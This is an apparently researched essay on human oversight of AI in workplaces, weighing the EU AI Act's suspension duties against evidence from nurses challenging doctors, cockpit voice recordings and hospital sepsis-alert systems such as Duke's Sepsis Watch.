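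Article 26 requires deployers to assign particular people, so the lack of a named post may matter less than it seems. But assigning several people can weaken responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their planning template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. In Sweden, by contrast, an employer knows who ordered a stop and whom it has to convince.

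The Act is stronger on stopping by default than it first appears. A deployer's duty to suspend a system begins when the deployer has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. Once an overseer has sent a clear written warning, executives who keep the system running may therefore find it hard to say that they did not know. California's law on data breaches helped privacy staff in a similar way. An overseer with no formal power over an executive could still point to Article 26 and a possible fine of 3% of turnover.

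That argument depends on someone being willing to write the warning. It also gives a cautious company a reason to prefer overseers who rarely put things in writing, and a company that chooses its own overseers can select for that. Overseers with protected tenure would be more likely to write such a warning, so the Act's weakness on tenure undermines its best feature.

When a Swedish representative stops work, the authority can tell the employer that the representative was right. Under Article 26, the regulator hears about a suspension only after the organization has decided on it, so an overseer whose manager refuses to suspend the system has no equivalent of the next-day inspection. The overseer can complain to the regulator, but the system would normally stay in use while the regulator investigated.

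Copying the strongest version of each feature would be a mistake. Quarantining a drug batch usually wastes money and time, but suspending a sepsis alert could lead to the deaths of patients whom staff would otherwise have treated sooner. Stopping by default therefore suits the power to block a new system much better than the power to suspend one that people already rely on. The AI Act has a weak form of this default for most of the listed uses. The vendor must assess a system before selling it, but can usually do the assessment itself. Suspension seems to need something closer to the Swedish model, with a quick stop that an outsider soon confirms or ends.

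Outside reviewers would also find it much harder to assess AI quickly. A labor inspector can look at a broken visor rule or a violent classroom and decide within a day, but working out whether a credit model treats applicants unfairly may take weeks of data analysis. Employers would resist giving anyone the power to keep a system off that long, and a stop would mean little if the system kept running during the review. A stop that expires after a few days unless the overseer produces evidence might work, although none of these laws has tried it.

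The older laws also differ in how they affect occupations. The radiation rule sets qualifications that reserve the work for people in a few fields. The drug rule reserves it for a function, and the Swedish rule for an elected or appointed role. The AI Act doesn't reserve it for anyone, so employers will mostly decide who does it. Survey evidence suggests they will often choose IT, legal or privacy departments. The Act's vague standard of "competence" also benefits associations that sell AI certificates.

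### Can oversight duties make flawed systems look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that required officials to oversee algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement.

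He argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, accept wrong advice, and sometimes override the algorithm in ways that add new bias. He also argues that because policymakers assume oversight works, it lets governments adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable or unfair to use. When something goes wrong, the official using the algorithm gets the blame, and the agency and vendor escape much of it.

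*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how the second step can happen. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, even though the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disagree with the score, but it was unclear whether they could tell a bad score from a good one.

One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* shares some of this worry, complaining that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea."

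The experimental evidence supports Green's first step only in part. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI, but adding people tended to make results worse where the AI was better. A nurse who can see a dialysis catheter that the software has no record of is in the first situation, while a clerk who rechecks thousands of fraud scores with no extra information is probably in the second.

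Most of this research also concerns overrides. It tests whether someone, usually alone and within minutes, can spot a bad output. Much less of it examines suspending a system after months of complaints and data. Gaube and colleagues propose a layered framework, as in their radiology example, that does not rely only on the person who watches single outputs. But they have not shown that organizations with such layers have fewer accidents.

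Another reply is that the AI Act requires other safeguards besides oversight. Vendors must manage risks, check their training data and meet accuracy requirements, and many public bodies must assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it. Green could answer that a company under pressure will still point to the human overseer first, because an overseer costs less than a better model.

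Green proposes moving the decision earlier. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval through a public process. This would give more weight to the power to block and resembles the quarantine of a drug batch. It seems well suited to welfare agencies and courts, where people cannot choose another provider. It is harder to imagine for the thousands of AI tools that private companies buy each year, and approval before launch would not catch faults that appear when a vendor later changes the system.

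Green is probably right about laws that provide only a right to override, and the AI Act could easily become one if deployers interpret "authority" narrowly. The duty to suspend is harder to satisfy with a symbolic appointment, because every suspension under Article 26 should produce a notice to a regulator. From December 2027, regulators could compare the number of notices with complaints and documented failures. Many failures and almost no suspensions in a sector would be strong evidence for Green's view.

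## When nurses challenge doctors, and when it works

Adam Hart refused an instruction from another nurse. Refusing a doctor is usually harder, and since the 1960s researchers have studied how often nurses do it. Most of this research isn't about AI, but any overseer of lower status will face the same problem as these nurses. The overseer has to notice that something is wrong, tell someone who can overrule the objection, and get that person to act.

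### Two experiments with opposite results

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 hospital nurses who did not know they were taking part. A man calling himself Dr. Smith telephoned each nurse on the ward, told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug named Astroten, and promised to sign the order later. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle in the medicine cabinet, labeled with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. The hospital did not allow nurses to take such orders by telephone.

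According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give the drug before a hidden observer stopped them. Eleven of them said afterward that they had been aware of the dose limit. Hofling also described the situation to 33 nurses and nursing students at another hospital, and 31 said they would not give the drug. This gap is a good reason to distrust later studies that ask people how they would behave.

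In 1977 Rank and Jacobson reported the opposite result. They had a doctor order an overdose of Valium, a sedative that nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues first. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared the dose as ordered. The other 16 tried to check whether the order was correct, according to Spiegeloog's *Power*.

Hofling's nurses depended on the caller for information about the drug and had nobody to ask for a second opinion. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can give the doctor a reason for refusing, as Simply Psychology points out, and a colleague can confirm that the order looks wrong. Nurses may also have become less deferential in the 11 years between the two publications. The groups were small, but the difference between 95% and 11% is far too large to attribute to chance. It is much harder to tell how much the familiar drug and the chance to consult colleagues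 each contributed, because Rank and Jacobson introduced both at once.

Hart was more like the nurses of 1977, because he knew what a large volume of fluid could do to a patient with failing kidneys. A nurse who cannot tell why an AI alert went off is more like Hofling's nurses.

### Who speaks up, and about what

*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviews 26 studies, 19 of them from the United States. It describes a person with a concern as judging whether speaking up will have any effect and whether it is safe. People hesitate when they fear reprisal, expect to look incompetent or think nobody will act. They are more likely to speak up when the danger to the patient is clear and when speaking up has gone well for them before. In one of the studies, nurses questioned doctors only in particular circumstances, such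 as when hospital policy supported the nurse's position.

Status does not always follow the formal hierarchy. The review also describes junior doctors who relied on influential "power nurses" for help and felt unable to refuse their requests, even when they strongly disagreed.

Evidence that speaking up protects patients was limited. Three of the studies linked hesitation to communication errors or harm. In another, 74% to 78% of resident and attending physicians recalled an occasion when a resident had spoken up to prevent an adverse event, but people probably remember the times they spoke up successfully better than the times they stayed silent. One study reported better technical performance in teams whose nurses spoke up more, but the review gives its p-value as 0.17, so that result could easily be chance.

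Training looked somewhat more promising. Interns and residents spoke up more after training in two studies, and in three others more participants said they felt able to. Okuyama and colleagues also warn that relying on colleagues to catch errors may make each person less careful. The study behind that warning interviewed very few people from each specialty, but the risk resembles the one Gaube and colleagues found in a hiring system with two overseers.

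In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) studied what makes people hesitate to speak up. They gave 1,013 Swiss cancer care staff, mostly nurses, four short descriptions of a colleague's mistake. Each description had eight versions, which varied details such as the colleague's seniority and who else was present.

| Colleague's mistake | Average rating of possible harm (1 to 7) | Share likely to speak up | Range across versions |
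|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check a prescription | 5.67 | 89% | 74%–96% |
| Forgetting to disinfect hands | 5.68 | 68% | 45%–81% |
| Breaking a safety rule when preparing medication | 5.79 | 90% | 82%–94% |
| Breaking a safety rule in a lumbar puncture | 5.60 | 79% | 59%–92% |

Respondents thought a missed hand disinfection was as dangerous as an unchecked prescription, but they were much less willing to mention it. This is probably because a question about a prescription can pass for a request for information, while a remark about dirty hands is hard to hear as anything but criticism. Respondents were least willing to speak up in the two scenarios where a senior doctor forgot to disinfect. They were also less willing to correct a senior doctor's prescription in front of several colleagues, and more willing when it involved a high-risk chemotherapy drug.

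Staff with managerial duties had 1.71 times the odds of saying they would speak up, although they rated the possible harm no differently from other staff. Their rank therefore seems to have affected how free they felt to speak. Doctors rated the possible harm slightly lower than nurses did (5.39 against 5.77), and Okuyama and colleagues report the same difference from another study. A doctor who dismisses a nurse's warning may therefore sincerely think the risk is small.

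These percentages all measure stated intentions, so they are probably too high. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* (Niederhauser and Schwappach, 2022) asked 471 staff at five Swiss rehabilitation clinics what they had actually done in the previous four weeks. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), nurses averaged 2.5 for speaking up and 1.6 for withholding a concern, while physicians averaged 1.9 and 1.1.

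Nurses can both speak up more and stay silent more if they run into more problems. They scored higher than physicians for noticing concerns (2.3 versus 1.9), though the differences among professions fell just short of statistical significance. A hospital that counts objections or silences therefore learns little about how willing its nurses are to speak unless it also knows how many problems they noticed. The comparison is also uncertain because only 24 physicians took part and the overall response rate was 32%.

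Managers in the same survey said they would be more likely to speak up in a hypothetical case, but they did not report having done so more often. Perhaps they come across fewer problems at the bedside, or they may overestimate their own courage, as people did in Hofling's study.

The most common barrier to speaking up was the belief that it would be ineffective, which 38% of respondents chose. The next most common were the presence of patients (26%) and the unpredictable reaction of the person concerned (25%). Nurses were much more likely than physicians to agree that they sometimes became discouraged because nothing changed. An employer that promises not to punish objectors addresses fear, but it will not persuade people to speak up if they think objecting is pointless.

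A nurse who avoids confronting a doctor can still file a written report afterward. Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2016), in *Incident reporting systems*, interviewed staff at an Ontario teaching hospital and found that nurses on the general medical wards filed far more reports than physicians did. The reports were mostly about patients' falls and medication errors. A nurse leader there doubted that many colleagues saw reporting as "a tool for physician improvement." So written reports may leave out the disagreements with doctors that nurses find hardest to raise in person.

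### Leaders who invite objections

For *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units about psychological safety, the shared belief that a team member can ask a question, admit a mistake or disagree without being humiliated or punished. Members of higher-status professions generally felt safer. The difference was smaller in units whose leaders invited contributions from others and showed that they valued them, a behavior Nembhard and Edmondson call leader inclusiveness.

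Their survey cannot show that inclusive leaders caused this, because a confident team may also describe its leader more kindly. Newer research mostly has the same weakness. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety* (Augusto, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 publications, and most of the quantitative studies among them measured leadership and safety at a single point in time. Across the publications, nurses spoke more freely when managers were present, listened and responded respectfully. Augusto and colleagues conclude that good leadership is not enough without wider support from the organization, and list heavy workloads and punitive workplaces among the barriers.

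Relying on inclusive leaders also makes a nurse's influence depend on which doctor is working that day. A formal rule could give the nurse the same standing with every doctor.

### Stopping a catheter insertion in Michigan

The best-known rule of this kind concerns central venous catheters, tubes that doctors place in a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids. Bacteria that enter with the tube can cause a fatal bloodstream infection. Peter Pronovost, an intensive care physician at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, wrote a checklist of precautions that doctors already knew, such as washing their hands and covering the patient with sterile drapes. Atul Gawande's article *The Checklist* (2007) recounts that the hospital's nurses watched doctors for a month and saw them skip at least one step with more than a third of patients. Pronovost then persuaded administrators to authorize nurses to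 stop a doctor who skipped a step.

The Keystone project took the method to intensive care units across Michigan, starting in 2004. If a doctor skipped a step on the checklist, a nurse could stop the catheter insertion unless it was an emergency. Pronovost and colleagues published results from 103 units in 2006. They counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day). The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half of the units reported no infections in that period. The average fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

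That is a very large improvement, but the nurses' authority was only one part of the project. The units also put all the supplies on one cart, trained their staff, discussed every day whether each patient still needed a catheter, and received regular reports of their infection rates. They adopted a broader safety program at about the same time. The published results do not show how often nurses stopped an insertion, and the project had no comparison group.

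Some of Michigan's improvement may have happened without the project, since the study had no comparison group. In England, about 200 intensive care units joined a similar program in stages. *Matching Michigan* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) found that infections fell by more than half, but they were already falling in units that had not yet started, and the decline did not speed up after the training. The package as a whole still probably works. Marsteller and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 45 American intensive care units to begin such a program immediately or later, and infections fell more in the units that began immediately.

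No study seems to have tested the nurses' authority separately. *Preventive bundles to reduce catheter-associated bloodstream infections in neonatal intensive care* (Schmid, Geffers and colleagues, 2018) covers 27 studies of similar packages for newborns. The packages reduced infections overall, but the assisting staff could stop an insertion in only five studies, and the units in those studies changed many other practices too. None of the 27 studies was a randomized trial, and Schmid and colleagues found signs that studies with favorable results were more likely to be published.

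Pronovost himself doubted that the checklist would give nurses much power elsewhere. In a 2010 commentary, *Learning Accountability for Patient Outcomes*, he wrote that when he asked hospital staff whether a new nurse would speak up if a senior physician didn't follow the checklist, they almost always said no. This is one person's account of informal conversations, but it fits the Swiss finding about senior doctors and hand disinfection. A nurse needs evidence that the administration will take her side, which a hospital can't provide just by copying a checklist.

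The nurses in Michigan had that support, but they also had a fairly easy judgment to make. A doctor either has put on sterile gloves or hasn't, and starting again takes a few minutes. Hart had to weigh one danger against another while the patient's blood pressure was already low. The authority to stop a doctor may work less well when a diagnosis is disputed than when a step has been skipped.

### Warnings in the cockpit

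A person who speaks up also needs someone to listen. In *Safety listening in organizations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) found 36 terms and definitions for the response to a safety concern, most of which focus on the listener's motives. Motives are hard to observe, but cockpit voice recorders preserve what pilots said to each other before an accident.

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants marked each time a crew member raised a hazard, then read the next three turns of conversation to see whether the others ignored the concern, rejected it, agreed with it or acted on it. Someone voiced a concern in all but two accidents, one of which was the bombing of Air India 182.

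The result is evidence against the common idea that planes crash because junior pilots are afraid to speak. Noort and colleagues contrast it with earlier research in which people raised only about 44% of their safety concerns, but the two figures measure different things. A crew that mentioned one hazard and kept quiet about five others would still count as having spoken up. The definition of speaking up was also broad enough to include a copilot's remark that there were a "lot of birds here" and hazards raised by captains, who did nearly half of the crews' talking. The recordings therefore do not establish that junior pilots nearly always challenge their captains.

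Some of the warnings were easy to miss. In 1974 the first officer of TWA 514 said of an unsteady instrument, "I hate the altitude jumping around." The captain started talking about a different instrument, and the aircraft later hit a mountain. The first officer had mentioned the problem but had not asked the captain to do anything about it.

Listening was repeatedly poor in 33 of the accidents, but in 82 others the research assistants found only good listening. Listening helps only if there is time to act and something to be done. The crew of SAS 751, for example, agreed that their engines were in trouble, but ice had already caused damage that they could not repair.

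The study also reports that crews listened less to junior members than to captains. This would be its most relevant finding for nurses, but the published statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives an F value of 1.345 with a p-value of 0.002, but with the degrees of freedom it lists, that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25. A similar mismatch affects the finding that listening improved after about 1981, when airlines began introducing teamwork training known as crew resource management. Both findings are plausible but need confirmation.

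Crews also spoke up less where listening was poor, but this relationship explained only about 4% of the variation among accidents. Both measures are averages over the same recording, so they cannot show which came first.

### What counts as good listening

*Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025), one of two follow-up studies on listeners, examined 45 crashes and near misses. It found that good listeners either acted on a concern or tried to understand it by asking questions and adding information. Poor listeners dismissed it or gave it "token" attention, as when a pilot confirmed an instruction to climb and kept descending. Open hostility was rare, and more often the listener was busy with something else.

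A person can listen well to advice and still reject it. After birds disabled both engines of US Airways 1549 in 2009, an air traffic controller offered the captain a runway at LaGuardia Airport. The captain said he couldn't reach it and landed in the Hudson River, and everyone survived. In 2001, a controller over Japan told the wrong plane to descend. Its crew obeyed, despite a climb instruction from their own collision warning system, and nearly hit another aircraft. A hospital that judged doctors by how many of nurses' objections they accepted would encourage the same mistake the Japanese crew made.

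*The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) turns these categories into a coding method that counts reasoned disagreement as good listening. Coders who used it agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 to 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hospitals could in principle use a similar method on recordings of ward rounds, if staff and patients consented.

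One of the near misses shows how a third party can get a warning taken seriously. In 1999 the crew of United 1448 got lost in thick fog after landing and ended up on an active runway. They told the controller, who did not believe them and cleared a FedEx plane for takeoff, which passed close above them. When they tried again, the controller told them to stand by and stop talking, and cleared another plane, US Airways 2998, to take off. Its crew refused to go near any runway until someone had worked out what was happening. The controller then questioned the United crew properly and found out where they were.

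The US Airways crew could not close the runway. They could only refuse to take off, just as Hart could only refuse to give the fluids. But their refusal delayed the airport's traffic, so the controller had to deal with it, whereas she could ignore the United crew's messages. For this reason, a refusal may have more influence than a warning, especially when the person refusing, unlike Hart, can't be replaced immediately.

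### What accident recordings leave out

Accident recordings can make warnings look ineffective even when they prevent most crashes. Suppose that 1,000 crews get into serious danger, all of them speak up, and the warnings save 900 flights. A researcher who collects accident recordings will see only the other 100 flights, all of which crashed despite a warning.

The 172 recordings have this problem. They are good evidence that speaking up does not always prevent an accident, but they can't be used to work out how often it does. Noort and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that airlines closely guard their data on normal flights and close calls. It is also impossible to tell from the transcripts whether a pilot who said nothing was worried.

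The later studies partly fix this by including near misses, which lets them compare worse incidents with milder ones. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis covering 412 incidents, found that good listening helped crews regain an accurate picture of their situation, and that incidents were less severe when they did. But the later studies still leave out problems that crews settle before they become incidents, and the study of 45 incidents also left out cases in which nobody spoke.

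Pilots also have a stronger motive to speak up than hospital staff do, because their own lives are at risk. A nurse who keeps quiet may have to live with a patient's death, but she is not in danger herself. People therefore probably keep quiet more often in hospitals than in these recordings, and more often still in a bank or a benefits office.

### An illustrative chain

A warning has to get through three steps before it stops anything. The overseer notices the hazard, speaks up about it, and persuades the listener to act. The chance that the hazard is stopped is the product of three probabilities:

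chance of noticing × chance of speaking, once noticed × chance of being heeded, once spoken

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from any study.

| Situation | Noticing | Speaking | Being heeded | Hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Staff speak up more | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Staff speak up more and listeners heed them more | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
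| Staff speak up more, but listeners tire of it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| The overseer can stop the activity alone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

At the starting point, the overseer notices 80% of hazards, but only 20% are stopped. Training that raises the chance of speaking up from 50% to 90% still leaves almost two-thirds of hazards in place. If listeners also respond more often, the share stopped rises to 65%. More speaking up and better responses cannot raise it above 80%, because nobody speaks up about a hazard they have not noticed.

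The steps can affect each other. If a course encourages staff to raise every small doubt, doctors may stop listening to them, and almost all of the benefit would disappear. Better listening could lead more staff to speak up, since so many of the Swiss rehabilitation staff said they stayed silent because speaking up was ineffective. The chain also counts only real hazards, so a listener who accepted every objection would score perfectly but would also halt a good deal of useful treatment.

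The bottom row shows the result when the overseer has the authority to halt work and doesn't need to persuade anyone. This doubles the starting result, but the overseer still doesn't challenge half of the hazards they notice. Authority might make people more willing to act, as Pronovost hoped, or less willing, because stopping a senior doctor is a bigger step than asking a question. The same doubt applies to the few laws that let employees stop dangerous work, since employees who use them also have to face colleagues afterward.

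### An escalation pathway in New Jersey

At a 691-bed hospital in New Jersey, a cardiologist prescribed dofetilide, a heart rhythm drug, to a patient whose electrocardiogram showed it was unsafe. Nurses and pharmacists noticed and objected emphatically, but the cardiologist insisted. The patient received the drug and developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. Training the staff to be more assertive would not have addressed the problem, because they had already spoken up.

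The hospital's reviewers concluded that the nurses had lacked a clear way to take their concern to someone else in time. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes the remedy, a list of people bedside staff can call, in order, when they think a doctor is endangering a patient. The list goes up to the hospital's most senior physicians. Department chairs and the medical executive committee endorsed it, which gives nurses the kind of visible support that Okuyama and colleagues found important.

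In the illustrative chain, the pathway gives a rejected warning a second chance. Suppose half of the staff whose warnings fail then call someone, and half of those calls succeed. The chance that a warning is heeded rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the share of hazards stopped rises from 0.20 to 0.25. The gain is modest because it depends on nurses being willing to raise the issue again right after losing an argument about it.

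About a year after the hospital introduced the pathway, Sur and colleagues began surveying its roughly 1,400 nursing staff. Only about 9% replied, and 27 of the 128 usable answers came from nurse managers or their assistants, who probably knew more about the pathway than most. Eighty-nine respondents had at some time worried that a doctor's or other provider's actions could harm a patient. More than half of them, including some long-serving staff, had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact beyond that provider and their own supervisor.

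About 79% of respondents said they would use the pathway in such a situation, and 34 said they already had. But 47% were unsure how to use it, and more than a third had never heard of it, although every nursing unit had received training. Only 46% agreed that it had made them more confident about reporting concerns. One respondent always feared retaliation from the doctor, but wrote that the most recent doctor had not retaliated and had become easier to trust.

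The copies posted at the nursing stations also had no telephone numbers. Nursing supervisors carried the full version, so a nurse who wanted to go over a doctor's head first had to find a supervisor or look up the number. The pathway does not appear to put a disputed drug on hold during the calls, so a determined doctor could go ahead with it. Sur and colleagues did not collect data on the calls, so nobody knows how often one has changed a doctor's order.

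## Nurses and hospital AI systems

Under the New Jersey pathway, each nurse decides whether a worry justifies calling someone senior. From November 2018, Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, instead instructed one group of nurses to phone a senior doctor whenever an AI system rated an emergency patient as likely to have sepsis.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke built the system, called Sepsis Watch, from its own patient records after an earlier warning system failed. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), the developers' own account, reports that the earlier system's pop-ups appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and that staff canceled 86% of all pop-ups. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an anthropologist's study of the project before its launch, reports that nurses dismissed 63.4% of alerts. At either rate, more pop-ups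 would probably have failed too, so the team put a nurse between the AI and the doctors.

The job went to rapid response nurses, who normally go to patients elsewhere in the hospital whose condition suddenly worsens. Nurses from the cardiac intensive care unit helped plan the work and began it on November 5, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*.

The model recalculated every patient's risk once an hour. On the nurse's iPad, patients with a score above 60% appeared in red, and patients who already met the criteria for sepsis appeared in black. For each patient in either group, the nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician decided to treat for sepsis, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment page and tracked the remaining steps. Otherwise the patient went to a page of screened cases.

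This reversed the usual order, in which doctors give instructions and nurses report back on patients. A rapid response nurse, who had usually never examined the patient, was calling the doctor already responsible for that patient's care. She couldn't explain the score, because the model's output doesn't include the reasons for it. At the 60% threshold, about one flagged patient in five was a true case. That may be a sensible rate for a disease that kills quickly, but most calls about patients in red would probably end with the doctor deciding against treatment. In the first few weeks, some doctors did not know about the program.

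Before calling a doctor, the nurses read the patient's full record so that they could answer the doctor's questions. One interviewee called this "due diligence." The design team had not planned this step; the nurses came up with it themselves to get doctors to listen. It gave them a clinical reason to offer along with the score, much as knowing about Valium gave the nurses in 1977 a reason to question an overdose.

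Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch for two years, and PS News (2023) reports that they saw it challenge the established balance of power between doctors and nurses. According to a summary of their findings by Data & Society, the research institute where Elish worked, nurses took on most of the work of fitting the system into the hospital, including the "emotional labor" of presenting risk scores to doctors tactfully.

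Elish and Watkins concluded that this work is often hidden and undervalued. The developers gave the nurses more credit, at least in print. Sendak and colleagues call them integral to the project and say they became experts at evaluating sepsis remotely. Duke also created a full-time job in recognition of the work the system required, but the job was to liaise between the developers, the nurses and other departments.

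Something similar may be happening at Mount Sinai in New York, where an AI agent now phones patients before a heart procedure. The unit's director told Scientific American that the agent had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse who has worked at the hospital for 37 years testified to the City Council that nurses still have to check the agent's work. It is unclear whether the 200 hours account for the time this takes.

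### Who could stop Sepsis Watch

Doctors kept the decision about each patient. Duke told the nurses that they could not diagnose or treat sepsis on their own. The emergency physician could override an alert, but the nurse had to call the physician even if the record made the score look wrong, though she could presumably say so on the call. This fits the prediction that higher-status occupations will keep making the judgments, although licensing rules would probably have led Duke to the same result.

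A committee of leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine, IT and the innovation team made decisions about the whole system, meeting monthly during the pilot. After the first month, the committee heard the nurses' feedback and changed a handful of procedures. The clinical team also talked candidly about turning the system off if it did not improve care.

Duke's one-page fact sheet for staff listed two conditions for discontinuing use of the model: its performance deteriorates, or clinical staff raise concerns about how people are using it. Few organizations have a written rule that makes ordinary staff's concerns grounds for stopping a system. But Duke's rule doesn't specify how many people must raise concerns or who then turns the system off. The innovation team ran the software, so it could probably turn it off fastest.

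It is unclear whether rapid response nurses at Duke still make the calls. The detailed accounts of their role cover the planning stage and roughly the first year of use, and Duke licensed the model to a company, Cohere Med, in July 2019. The accounts are also not fully independent of the developers. Elish had her own funding, but she coauthored both the developers' paper and the study with Watkins.

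WellSpan Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, gave remote nurses a similar job. They screen sepsis alerts and recommend a response to the bedside team. AHRQ PSNet, a federal website on patient safety, reports that the WellSpan team disabled the alerts immediately after surgery, when vital signs commonly resemble those of sepsis. The suspension covered only one group of patients, in whom the alerts were predictably wrong, and a dialysis exception in Henderson could have worked in much the same way.

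### Does the nurse's response change the doctor's?

At Duke, the doctor heard about an alert only through the nurse. In many other hospitals both can see it, and the nurse may act first. In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland to study how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect physicians' compliance with the recommended process of care.

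If a nurse's prompt response makes the doctor more likely to complete the recommended steps, nurses have influence over treatment that is not in their job descriptions. A correlation between the two responses would not by itself show this, because nurses and doctors may both move faster for a patient who is plainly very ill. Compliance is also an imperfect measure of good judgment. Hart's refusal would have counted as noncompliance, although it may have protected the patient.

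Ayvaci and Özer had earlier worked with Adjerid on a hospital's redesign of sepsis care around a fixed-rule alert. In *Value of Algorithm-Enabled Process Innovation* (2023), they estimated that the redesign would save 181 lives among 3,739 patients with sepsis, or about five in every 100. The benefit depended on the staff's workload and the alerts' accuracy. An estimate that large is a good reason not to judge sepsis alerts only by their false alarms, and it helps explain why a hospital would want nurses to follow them.

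### Which nurses expect to override an alert

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The hospital was gradually adding AI tools that scored patients' risk, reordered nurses' task lists and suggested text for their notes. The nurses read eight short scenarios and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the AI's recommendation. The researchers then divided the nurses into three groups.

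| Group | Share of nurses | Strain from work | Intention to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over-trusting" | 26.8% | Lowest | Weakest |
| "Balanced" | 41.0% | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| "Resistant" | 32.2% | Highest, with the least psychological safety | Strongest |

The names of the groups are misleading. The researchers sorted the nurses by alert fatigue, moral distress, mental workload, psychological safety, resilience and sleep problems, not by how much they trusted AI. They chose the names afterward by looking at each group's answers about AI. So an "over-trusting" nurse is mainly one who sleeps well and is coping with the job. Nobody checked whether the hospital's alerts were accurate, so it is impossible to tell whether a nurse trusts them too much.

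The scale has the same problem. In one scenario, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse rates how likely she is to dismiss the alert and continue with her plan. Dismissing it could reflect carelessness or good nursing. A nurse with Hart's views about fluids and failing kidneys might well have scored as resistant.

"Resistant" also exaggerates how defiant these nurses were. On a scale from 8 to 40, nurses with high alert fatigue averaged 18.9. That was about twice the average for nurses with low alert fatigue (9.4), but still on the compliant side of the midpoint, 24.

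Most importantly, the survey measured intentions at a single time. It included no records of what nurses did with real alerts, and only 47 of the 239 nurses had received formal training on any of the tools. In Hofling's study, what nurses said they would do was almost the opposite of what other nurses did. A gap even half that size would make the Romanian percentages useless for predicting what nurses do on the wards. A single survey also can't show whether tiring alerts make nurses want to override, or whether nurses who dislike the system find its alerts more tiring.

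Nurses who felt less psychologically safe had a stronger intention to override, even after the researchers adjusted for their other measures. This can fit with earlier research, in which people who felt safe were readier to object, because dismissing an alert on a screen takes no courage when nobody has to hear about it. Clej and colleagues suggest that overrides may become reflexive or covert where staff do not feel safe. If so, a hospital with many overrides and few complaints has a problem, because each silent override might protect one patient, but nobody learns that the system needs fixing. Exhaustion could also explain the result, since exhausted people may give gloomy answers to every question on a form.

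*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 162 nurses in Shanghai who had used an AI system for triage, or deciding how urgently each new patient needs care, for at least three months. Nurses who felt safe to question the system also had a more favorable view of using it. The standardized coefficient was 0.40, about as large as the one for the quality of the system's explanations. This is another one-time survey, but it suggests that managers who want staff to accept AI have little to gain from discouraging objections.

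The Shanghai nurses could also override the AI without asking anyone. The AI recommended one of four urgency levels, the nurse made the final decision, and doctors did not routinely take part until later. Triage was already nursing work in those hospitals, so this supports the prediction that the power to override a single output stays with whoever controls the case. The nurses at Duke lacked that power because diagnosing sepsis was already the doctors' job.

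### The union's figures on overrides

National Nurses United, the American union that wants hospitals to protect nurses who disregard automated advice, ran its own survey in 2024. Reports of the results give two figures for nurses who could not override AI, 29% and 40%. These are shares of different groups of nurses, so neither figure corrects the other and averaging them would be a mistake.

The choice of denominator can change the impression a survey gives. Suppose 1,000 nurses reply, 500 of them work with AI scores, and 200 of those cannot change a score. Those 200 are 40% of the nurses who work with the scores but 20% of everyone who replied. The 40% figure is better for judging the tools, and the 20% figure for judging how many nurses have the problem.

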